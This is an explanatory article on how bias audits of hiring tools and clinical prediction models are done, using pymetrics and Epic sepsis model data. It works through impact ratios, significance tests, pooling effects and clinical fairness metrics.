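# Bias audits of AI systems used in clinical and hiring decisions

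## What a bias audit is and which decisions it covers

A bias audit is a structured measurement of whether an AI system's outputs, errors or effects differ between groups of people. An auditor might compare how often a hiring tool recommends Black and white applicants for interviews, or check whether a hospital warning system misses illness more often in women than in men. Most audits compare protected groups, which are defined by characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023.

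*Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, describes a bias audit as a narrow test of one hypothesis about a software system, usually done by comparing the system's inputs with its outputs. The method comes from social science, where researchers tested employers for discrimination by sending out identical job applications under different names and comparing the replies. A clean result covers only what the auditor tested, so a tool that treats men and women alike may still turn away older applicants. A bias audit is much narrower than a financial audit, in which the auditor tries to check everything.

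A bias audit is different from an accuracy test or a validation study. An accuracy test yields one figure for everybody, which can hide poor results for a small group. If a tool is correct for 95% of the 900 people in a large group and 60% of the 100 people in a small one, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%. In a validation study, researchers check whether a model works as well in a new setting as its developer reported. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this for 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They then ran what they called a fairness audit as a separate analysis, splitting the same patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity.

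An impact assessment is broader than a bias audit and usually comes earlier, to anticipate how a system could affect people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes the Canadian government's version as a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. An agency has to complete it before the system goes into production, so there may be no real decisions to measure yet.

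New York's bias audit law covers tools that substantially help an employer screen candidates at any point in hiring or promotion, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), a guide for employers. It does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, since those people are not yet candidates. The range of clinical decisions is wider. *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias* (Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues) lists diagnosis, treatment, prognosis, triage, sorting patients by risk and allocating resources. The research reviewed in *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023) includes studies of emergency triage, kidney and lung transplants, cancer screening and ventilator rationing.

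### From score to decision

Most of these tools use information about a person to calculate a score, then turn the score into a recommendation using a threshold that someone has set. A human then acts on the recommendation or ignores it.

For example, clients of pymetrics, a vendor (a company that builds such tools), send their job applicants to play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people who already do the job from that of random profiles in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.5 the output is "recommend", below it "do not recommend", and the employer decides whom to interview. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications that went through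 this process between 2018 and 2022. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The average position received 2,404 applications, so applicants who weren't recommended had little chance of anyone looking at their applications.

Unequal treatment can enter at any of these points. If the employees an employer picks as examples are mostly young men, the model is trained mostly on how young men play. A game that rewards fast reactions may disadvantage some disabled applicants for a job that doesn't need speed. Raising or lowering the threshold changes who passes, and may change pass rates by different proportions in different groups. Employers also use the output differently. Some ask for a red, yellow and green display, and others ask for five tiers.

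Bias can also enter before the software runs. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, mapped seven stages in the recruitment service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. An analyst there turns an employer's wishes into filters and keywords, runs a search on a commercial platform, reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist. Nobody records why the analyst chose those keywords or whom the search left out. An auditor who tested only the platform would miss any bias in the analyst's query.

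The clinical example is version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Wong and colleagues validated. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The model uses 66 features of the patient's electronic record to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital sets its own threshold. When a score crosses it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. Epic Systems, the vendor, reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using this version.

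Bias can also enter sepsis alerts in several ways. The vendor advises against relying on any score from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and at the University of Michigan this rule removed 30.1% of sepsis cases from Wong and colleagues' analysis. If staff draw blood later from one group of patients than from others, the group tested later loses its early warning. The alert threshold is chosen locally and has large effects. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four health systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. Clinicians may also respond faster to an alert about one patient than about another.

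*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* separates the algorithm's decision from the clinician's final decision and judges fairness by the final one, because it determines what happens to the patient. That seems right in principle, but auditors often cannot follow a case that far. The pymetrics data stop at the recommendation, and Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect data on what employers do with its shortlists.

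### Right and wrong answers

When the correct answer can be established later, each recommendation falls into one of four categories. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, using a threshold of 25. The two figures for patients without sepsis are approximations calculated from the paper's reported error rate.

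| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the patient | 650 true positives | about 3,830 false positives |
| Model did not flag the patient | 399 false negatives | about 27,070 true negatives |

A false negative is a patient who developed sepsis with no alert in the preceding eight hours. A false positive is an alert about a patient who never developed it. The model flagged 650 of the 1,049 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 62%. Only 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, which means about six false alerts for each true one. These counts depend on treating each hospital stay as one case. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every prediction separately, they found about 24 false alerts for each true one.

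A bias audit involves making the same table for each group and comparing the results. The model's sensitivity was 64.7% in men and 58.9% in women, and 63.1% in white patients and 59.7% in Black patients. Tuttle and colleagues considered performance similar across sex and race. Only 77 of the Black patients' stays involved sepsis, and the model flagged 46 of them, so flagging three more would have closed the racial gap. The model caught 67.1% of cases in patients over 69 but 35.2% in patients under 34, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

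No one can complete this table for a hiring tool, because rejected applicants never do the job and so nobody learns whether rejecting them was a mistake.

### Two traditions

Bias audits of hiring tools compare groups by selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool recommends or advances. Across all pymetrics positions combined, Bommasani and colleagues found a selection rate of 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, though the gap was much wider in some jobs. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.90. Under a US rule of thumb from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, which means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The ratio doesn't account for how well any of the applicants would have done the job.

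Clinical audits compare how well a model works in each group. Equal selection rates would make little sense for sepsis, which occurred in 7.0% of the oldest patients' stays in Tuttle and colleagues' sample and 0.7% of the youngest patients'. Auditors instead check whether the model misses a larger share of the sick people in one group. Tipton and colleagues cite a program for detecting opioid misuse that overlooked 32% of the Black patients who were misusing opioids and 17% of the white ones. Auditors also check whether a given score means the same thing for everyone. Chin and colleagues call an algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. Researchers test a version of this by measuring calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and how often the outcome occurs.

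The two traditions also have different aims. Jobs are scarce, so recommending one applicant usually comes at another's expense. The right choice is also open to dispute. For example, pymetrics models learn to recognise people who resemble current staff, but those people won't necessarily do the work well. A diagnosis is different because doctors can often check it later, and patient and doctor both want it to be correct. *Predictably unequal*, a paper on clinical prediction, distinguishes between decisions by whether the parties' interests compete. A lender and a borrower want different things from a credit score, so they need a standard of fairness to settle their claims, but much of medicine has no such conflict.

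The distinction between hospitals and employers is not clear-cut, though. A score that decides who gets a kidney or a ventilator favors some people over others, much as a hiring tool does, so an auditor has reason to check who was chosen as well as who was misjudged. The later check is also not always independent of the people whose decisions are in question. Both sepsis studies counted a case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis went untreated were recorded as not having it.

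### Who does the audit

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited. In a first-party audit, the company's staff test the tool. They can usually see everything and are well placed to get problems fixed, but the public rarely learns the results. A second-party auditor is an outside contractor, whose access and freedom to publish depend on the contract. Third-party auditors, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups, have no contract with the company and often work without its consent. They seldom see the code, so they send the system test cases, set up fake accounts or recruit volunteers to report what the system shows them.

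People use the terms "external," "third-party" and "independent" loosely. Cen and Alur call a paid outsider an "external" auditor. Researchers published an open letter after pymetrics marketed an audit it had paid for as a third-party audit. In New York, the vendor can hire the "independent auditor," as long as that person does not work for or have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer and had no part in building or using the tool. Some work falls in between, such as the study by Bommasani and colleagues, who got their data from pymetrics under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the research.

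### The steps of an audit

Outsiders may first have to find out whether an organisation uses an AI system. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents a seven-stage scheme by Ojewale and colleagues that starts with this discovery. Clinical and hiring audits then go through much the same steps.

1. Set the scope: which tool, which version, which period, and how much of the process around it. At Barcelona Activa, Galdón-Clavell included the analysts as well as the platform.
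2. Choose the groups. New York requires sex, race and ethnicity, and also intersectional groups, which two or more characteristics define together, such as Black women. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.
3. Choose the outcome to compare, for instance a recommendation, a place on a shortlist or a missed case of sepsis.
4. Get the data, and find out what they lack. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race. New York does not let auditors fill such gaps by guessing.
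5. Choose the metric. By sensitivity, the sepsis model in Tuttle and colleagues' study did worst in patients under 34. By the area under the curve, which measures how reliably a model scores sick patients above healthy ones at any threshold, it did better in them (0.87) than in patients over 69 (0.75). Wong and colleagues used the area under the curve in their fairness audit and found no major differences that a group's sepsis rate did not explain. That measure alone would not reveal a gap in sensitivity like the one near Boston.
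6. Fix a threshold for concern, ideally before seeing the results. Galdón-Clavell used an impact ratio of 0.80 together with a test of whether chance could explain the difference. Wong and colleagues set no comparable number.
7. Report. In New York the employer must publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each category, their selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios.

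New York's law does not require employers to act on the results of a bias audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply to them. Some researchers would consider an audit that ends with the measurements unfinished. Birhane and colleagues include accountability in an audit's purpose, and *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) adopts their definition.

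## Comparing selection rates in hiring

An auditor calculates each group's selection rate, $s_g$, and impact ratio, $r_g$, as follows, where $s_{\text{top}}$ is the highest selection rate of any group:

$$s_g = \frac{\text{number recommended in group } g}{\text{number assessed in group } g}, \qquad r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\text{top}}}$$

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 100 of the men and 38 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 38%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. That is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. In US practice, a ratio below the threshold is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself make the employer's conduct illegal. If the tool had advanced two more of the women, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the tool would have passed.

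With so few applicants, the gap could also be luck. To check, auditors use a two-sample z-test, which compares the gap with the typical gap that chance would produce if the tool had the same underlying rate for both groups:

$$z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_g}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{top}}} + \frac{1}{n_g}\right)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people assessed in each group, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate for both groups combined, 138 of 300, or 0.46. The denominator is 0.061 and the gap is 0.12, so z is about 1.97. The usual cut-off is 1.96, because chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in only about 5% of samples. The tool clearly fails the four-fifths rule but only narrowly fails the z-test.

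### When the ratio and the z-test disagree

With half as many applicants, the tool would advance 50 of 100 men and 19 of 50 women. The ratio is still 0.76, but z falls to about 1.39, a value chance could easily produce. Because z grows with the square root of the number of applicants, a gap of this size is statistically significant only with about 300 applicants or more. A small employer could use an equally biased tool for years without ever having enough applicants for one job to make the gap statistically significant.

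In very large samples, even a small difference in selection rates can be statistically significant. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an audit of pymetrics for New York's law, gives selection rates of 55.4% for 161,030 white applicants and 53.8% for 48,690 Hispanic applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.97, which few people would worry about, but z is about 6, so the small difference is almost certainly not due to chance.

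Statisticians would call the Hispanic gap statistically significant but not practically significant. According to *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment*, the US guidelines and professional standards recommend statistical tests alongside the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. This protects vendors from false alarms but can miss real gaps in small applicant pools. For samples of fewer than 30, BABL AI requires Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of each possible result directly instead of approximating it.

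An auditor who reports only ratios will sometimes flag a disparity that depends on a single applicant. A sample table in New York's rule, as published by American Legal Publishing, shows a tool selecting 7 of 17 applicants in a Native American or Alaska Native category, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90.

### The choice of benchmark

The ratio also depends on which group has the highest rate, so leaving out groups below 2% of the data, as New York allows, can change every other group's result. The highest rate in the pymetrics audit was 66.7%, for 729 Native American or Alaska Native women. They made up less than 2% of the data and were excluded, so white women, at 59.8%, became the benchmark, and the lowest ratio in the table was 0.87, for Asian women. Measured against the excluded group, Asian women would have had a ratio of 0.78, and Asian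 men and Black men 0.79. The exclusion has a good reason, since 2% of a small data set might be five people, but with 729 people, a gap of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Choosing the benchmark after seeing the results also makes gaps look somewhat more statistically significant than they are. The z-test assumes that the auditor picked the two groups in advance. When the benchmark is instead whichever of seven racial groups has the highest selection rate, that rate is partly due to chance.

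An audit's result also depends on whether the auditor compares success rates or rejection rates. Suppose a tool passes 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but the tool rejects Black applicants five times as often. *Race and Mortality Revisited* ranks four employers by relative differences in success, relative differences in rejection, absolute differences and odds ratios, and gets four different orders. The ranking by rejection is the exact reverse of the ranking by success. The four-fifths rule is therefore least sensitive when a tool passes most applicants, so an auditor of such a tool should report rejection rates as well.

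### Tools that produce a score

Many hiring tools score each applicant and leave the decision to the employer, so there is no selection rate to calculate until someone sets a cut-off. New York uses a scoring rate instead, which American Legal Publishing gives as the rate at which people in a category score above the median of the whole sample. This is equivalent to assuming that the employer advances the top half of applicants. The auditor calculates the share of each group above the median and divides it by the highest group's share.

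The city had first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then dropped the idea. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither comparing averages nor comparing the share of each group above the median can reliably detect bias. By their definition, a scoring tool treats groups equally only if the same share of each group scores above the cut-off wherever it is set, so equal shares above the median are not enough.

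Ten women and ten men are enough to show the problem:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Women | 41, 43, 45, 47, 49, 51, 53, 55, 57, 59 |
| Men | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 64, 70, 76, 82, 88 |

The median of all 20 scores is 50. Five women and five men score above it, so New York's impact ratio is 1. Women and men also both average 50, so the city's earlier method would have shown no difference either. But the five highest and five lowest scores all belong to men. An employer who interviews only the top five applicants will interview no women, and one who rejects only the bottom five will reject half the men and no women, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.5.

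Filippi and colleagues built three examples of this kind. In one, both groups' scores follow bell curves centred on 50, but one group's are more spread out. In another, one group's scores cluster around 50 and the other's around 20 and 80, much like the men's above. In the third, the lower halves of the two groups are identical and the upper halves centre on 70 and 80, so the disparity appears only when the employer is selective. That case matters most in practice, because an employer with thousands of applicants for one job will not interview half of them.

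The median method was also tested on real data. A recruitment company supplied scores from ten models for 77,460 candidates, along with the cut-off it actually used, 50 out of 100. Each model was checked for disparities by sex and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four of them, the median and the real cut-off gave different results under the four-fifths rule. The median method missed a disparity in three of these, and in the fourth it flagged one that was absent at the real cut-off.

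This is weaker evidence than the constructed examples. One of the three missed disparities, for Black candidates, was a ratio of 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the real cut-off, which is hardly a difference. The other two were larger and concerned people of two or more ethnicities, whose ratio for one model was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In the other 16 comparisons, the median gave the same result as the cut-off, perhaps because the company's cut-off was near the middle. A company that advanced only the top 10% of candidates would be a harder test of using the median.

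Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. Both start from the impact ratio $r_g(p)$ that a group would have if the employer rejected a proportion $p$ of all applicants:

$$\text{AucDI}_g = \int_0^1 r_g(p)\,dp, \qquad \text{PfDI}_g = \text{share of values of } p \text{ for which } r_g(p) \ge 0.8$$

AucDI is the average ratio over all possible cut-offs. PfDI is the proportion of cut-offs at which the group's ratio would meet the four-fifths rule. For the model just mentioned, Black candidates had a PfDI of 0.33, so their ratio would meet the rule at a third of the possible cut-offs.

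Averaging can also miss disparities. AucDI was 0.83 and 0.84 for the people of two or more ethnicities whom the median method missed, so both results would have passed at a threshold of 0.8. PfDI flagged both cases, but Filippi and colleagues found that it flags disparities more often in general. They accept that the auditor should use the employer's cut-off if it is known. If it isn't, plotting the ratio at every cut-off seems better than any single number, since a reader can then look at the part of the curve that matches how selective the employer is. For tools that rank applicants, Filippi and colleagues point to measures that give more weight to the top places, because being 100th on a list is close to being rejected.

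### How pooling hides disparities

A vendor's tool may screen applicants for hundreds of jobs, and an auditor who adds all the jobs together can lose the disparities in each. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by Bommasani and colleagues of their study, illustrates this with warehouse and finance jobs. With some numbers added, it looks like this:

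| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 (white applicants) |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (Black applicants) |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The selection rates for both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are statistically significant, with z around 3. When the two jobs are pooled, the selection rates are exactly equal. But people apply to a particular job, so a Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing from the higher selection rate for Black applicants at the warehouse.

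Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose a tool selects 80% of applicants of every race for one job and 20% for another. If 80 of 100 white applicants apply for the first job and 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the second, with the rest of each group applying for the other job, the pooled rates are 68% and 32%, a ratio of 0.47. An auditor relying on the pooled rates would flag the tool even though it selected both groups at the same rate in each job.

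New York City allows audits to pool data across employers. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers when an employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' historical data, and Bommasani and colleagues read the city's worked example as merging all of that data. BABL AI's audit similarly published a single set of tables covering all the models that pymetrics had used in 2022 to assess candidates for employers with a presence in New York. The ratios were 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and the tool passed the audit.

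The published tables also disagree on something more basic, the number of men and women. The table by sex lists 197,821 men and 250,692 women. In the table by race and sex, the men add up to 237,416, which is more than the total number of men, and the women add up to 186,071. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels in one of the tables. If so, a reader cannot tell from the summary whether the tool recommended men or women more often.

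*Gender equity in hiring* reports results for another vendor's personality-based algorithm one model at a time. Women had the lower selection rate in 124 models, with an average ratio of 0.91, and men had the lower rate in 84, with an average of 0.90. The ratio fell below 0.8 in eight of the models that disadvantaged women and three of those that disadvantaged men. That is a small share, and the eight were close to 0.8, but in a pooled figure the disparities against women and men would have offset each other.

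### The pymetrics data, one position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues did the same for pymetrics on a much larger scale. Their data covered 4.2 million applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The pooled selection rates were 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, so every group passes the four-fifths rule.

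They then calculated the ratio and the z-test separately for each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. Even if a tool were perfectly fair, about 5% of the tests would come out as significant by chance, or about 39 of the 772 positions. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the tests from the strongest evidence to the weakest and sets a stricter standard than 5% for nearly all of them. The strongest result has to meet a standard 772 times as strict, the next one half as strict as that, and so on. The aim is to keep flukes to no more than about 5% of the positions still counted as significant.

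| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions tested, not of all 1,746. The positions in that 10.62% attracted many applicants, so a tenth of positions accounts for a quarter of Black applicants' applications, 39,986 in all. Counting people instead of applications, 30.70% of Black applicants and 18.53% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact on their group. Stanford HAI's summary says 26% of Black applicants did, but in the paper 26% is the share of their applications.

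If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The Asian total is larger because pymetrics received about five times as many applications from Asian applicants as from Black applicants.

The correction removes 54 of the 136 positions with apparent adverse impact on Black applicants. It is appropriate for a statement about the vendor as a whole because it guards against chance results. But Bommasani and colleagues say the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to an agency investigating one employer, which considers only that employer's positions.

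After correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Even averaging by occupation hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. The average ratio for Black or Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, which had eight positions tested for Black applicants and ten for Asian applicants.

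Black women fared worse by some measures than Black applicants as a whole. Adverse impact on Black women appeared in 8.48% of the positions tested, but 50.78% of Black women applied to at least one of those positions. When applicants were compared by sex alone, only 17 positions had adverse impact on women and one on men.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that their totals are too low because they could not count the roughly 60% of applicants who had not stated their race, or test positions where too few applicants had stated it. They are probably right about the number of people affected. The share of positions affected is less certain, because applicants who don't state their race may get different results from those who do, which could move the ratios either way.

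The study also applies a US standard to applicants from all over the world. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Some of the positions may therefore be outside US employment law, though that would not change the disparities themselves.

#### What pymetrics had said

pymetrics took bias more seriously than many vendors. It said that it removed bias from each algorithm before use and checked the algorithms frequently afterwards (pymetrics, 2023). An outside study that it paid for confirmed the training safeguards in seven models. Its own researchers also published an analysis of 60 models that had assessed about 400,000 candidates for 26 employers. The average ratio of Black to white selection rates was 0.93, and the researchers concluded that the method worked.

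However, the models' ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, about a tenth of the models would have been below 0.8. That is close to what Bommasani and colleagues later found, although their test was stricter. The main disagreement may therefore be over whether to report an average, rather than over the facts. Since the law applies to each job separately, the figures for individual positions seem the better guide.

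Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

Nobody knows why models trained to pass the four-fifths rule failed it in use. The real applicants may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the models, a possibility the company had given as a reason for continued checks. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, offered two guesses to Smith (2026), in *Q&A*. The first is that the way people play the games may be a proxy for race. For example, one game measures appetite for risk by having applicants pop balloons, and someone who has been poor may have learned to be careful. The second is that the current employees on whom pymetrics trains each model may not be very diverse. Bana stressed that the study contains no causal evidence.

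### Repeated rejection

A selection rate is the share of applications that succeed, so it cannot show whether the same people receive most of the rejections. If a tool rejects 40% of applicants for each of ten jobs, the selection rate for each job is 60% whether it rejects the same people every time or different people each time.

Bommasani and colleagues followed individuals across employers and found that rejections cluster on the same people. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position rejected half its applicants and decided independently, these figures would be roughly 6% and 0.1%. The researchers' baseline used each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rates were above it for every number of applications. Most applicants never faced this problem, since 84% applied only once. The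 4% figure represents only about 20 people, because 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The 10% figure is based on a much larger group of 35,712 people.

Part of the explanation is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Somebody who applied to two employers that used the same model got the same score twice. This was rare, though. More often, the employers used different models that gave similar weight to the same results.

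The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models to find out whether anyone would be rejected by all of them. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. But an applicant who applied to plausible jobs would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

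Bommasani and colleagues attribute the clustering to employers' reliance on a single vendor. They mainly compare their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejections were spread as if each company had decided independently.

The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Someone with weak skills will get more rejections everywhere, even from unconnected employers. The researchers had no measure of applicant quality and acknowledge that this affects their finding on repeated rejection. It does not affect their finding on adverse impact, because applicant quality is not a factor in the four-fifths rule. Rejections do cluster, but it is still unclear how much of the clustering comes from employers sharing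 a vendor.

### Job performance and equal qualifications

The impact ratio does not measure how well a tool predicts job performance. A useless tool that recommended applicants by coin toss would have a ratio close to 1 in any large pool, while a tool with a ratio of 0.7 might predict performance well. Bommasani and colleagues could not say whether the people pymetrics recommended did their jobs better than the people it rejected would have, or even how well the models matched what employers wanted.

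Equal selection rates can also conceal unequal treatment of equally qualified people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each could do the job. The tool recommends 40 men, all of them suitable, and 40 women, of whom only 20 are suitable. The impact ratio is 1. But a suitable man had an 80% chance of a recommendation and a suitable woman had a 40% chance. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* gives a version of the ratio that counts only suitable candidates:

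$$\frac{P(\text{recommended} \mid \text{woman, suitable})}{P(\text{recommended} \mid \text{man, suitable})} = \frac{0.40}{0.80} = 0.5$$

A tool can also have a low impact ratio while selecting suitable men and women at the same rate. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women were suitable and the tool recommended exactly those people, the ordinary impact ratio would be 0.67 and the ratio among suitable candidates would be 1. Whether that tool is fair depends on how the employer decided who was suitable and how relevant the requirement is to the job.

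An auditor using the second formula has to know which applicants were suitable, including those who never got an interview. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* proposes a related method that adjusts disparities for an estimate of risk or, in hiring, of how productive each person would be. That estimate requires outcome data, which analysts sometimes lack, according to the paper.

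Bana told Smith that employers should occasionally let a random subset of applicants past the screen and see how they do. This would show whether interviewers also reject the people the software would have rejected. To learn how those people perform at work, the employer would also have to hire some of them.

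## Comparing errors and risk estimates across patient groups

An auditor can usually count a clinical model's mistakes in each group, unlike a hiring tool's, but there is less agreement on how to compare the counts. *Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics*, a news summary of a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports 63 fairness metrics, many without clear clinical validation, across 42 publications. Auditors mostly start from five basic metrics: sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value, the area under the curve and calibration.

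### Five metrics and their weak points

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and the disease is twice as common in group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 100 |
| True positives (TP) | 160 | 80 |
| False negatives (FN) | 40 | 20 |
| False positives (FP) | 160 | 80 |
| True negatives (TN) | 640 | 820 |

For any group $g$:

$$\text{sensitivity}_g = \frac{TP_g}{TP_g + FN_g}, \qquad \text{specificity}_g = \frac{TN_g}{TN_g + FP_g}, \qquad \text{PPV}_g = \frac{TP_g}{TP_g + FP_g}$$

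The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 50% in both groups. Its specificity is 80% in group A and 91% in group B.

A gap in sensitivity means sick people in one group go undetected more often and wait longer for treatment. Sensitivity is misleading on its own, because a model that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. It also depends on how ill the patients are. If people in one group tend to reach hospital late, with obvious disease, the model will catch more of their cases without being any better at reading their records. The calculation leaves out patients whose illness was never diagnosed.

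Where specificity is lower, healthy people get more false alarms, which can lead to needless blood tests or antibiotics. When the disease is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if specificity is high. If 10 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a specificity of 95% still produces about 50 false alarms.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. In a group with a low PPV, more of the people treated didn't need treatment, and clinicians may learn to ignore alerts about that group. But PPV also falls as a disease becomes rarer, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If both were 80%, PPV would be 50% in group A, where 20% of patients have the disease, and 31% in group B, where 10% do.

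The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one:

$$\text{AUC}_g = P(\text{score}_i > \text{score}_j \mid i \text{ sick},\ j \text{ healthy, both in group } g)$$

A low AUC in one group means that the model sorts those patients badly, so sick people may wait behind healthy ones. The metric is popular because it needs no threshold, the reason given in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) for making the AUC gap its main measure of fairness. But two groups with the same AUC can have very different numbers of missed diagnoses at the threshold a hospital uses. In this example, every score in group B is 30 points lower than its counterpart in group A, and the model flags scores above 50:

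| | Scores of sick patients | Scores of healthy patients | AUC | Sick patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 44, 64, 74, 84, 94 | 32, 34, 38, 48, 58 | 0.92 | 1 of 5 |
| Group B | 14, 34, 44, 54, 64 | 2, 4, 8, 18, 28 | 0.92 | 3 of 5 |

Subtracting 30 from everyone's score doesn't change the order within the group, so it doesn't change the AUC. An auditor who compared only AUCs would pass a model that misses three times as many sick people in group B.

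*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a group-level AUC to address this. The metric counts every pair of one sick and one healthy patient in which at least one belongs to the group, so it also covers how the group's members rank against everyone else. The researchers tried it on PREVENT, an equation that predicts cardiovascular disease, with 166,088 test patients. The ordinary AUC was almost the same for Hispanic patients (0.781) and non-Hispanic patients (0.777), but the group-level AUC was 0.710 for Hispanic patients and 0.785 for non-Hispanic patients.

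However, a related metric that accounts for when each patient fell ill reversed the order, with 0.841 for Hispanic patients and 0.775 for the others. Conflicting results about which group the equation serves worse are hard to act on. A simpler remedy is to report sensitivity at the hospital's own threshold alongside the AUC.

A model is calibrated in a group if, for every score $s$,

$$P(\text{sick} \mid \text{score} = s,\ \text{group } g) = s$$

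If a risk score is well calibrated for a patient group, 30% of the patients in that group with a predicted risk of 30% should turn out to be sick. Auditors often summarise departures from calibration as the expected calibration error. They sort patients into bands by score, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the proportion who were sick in each band, and average the differences, giving more weight to bands with more patients.

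A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the ten-patient groups above. Half of each group is sick, but the average score is 57 in group A and 27 in group B. Group B's scores badly understate its risk if they are read as percentages. This does the most harm when doctors act on the score itself, for instance to decide who needs preventive medicine.

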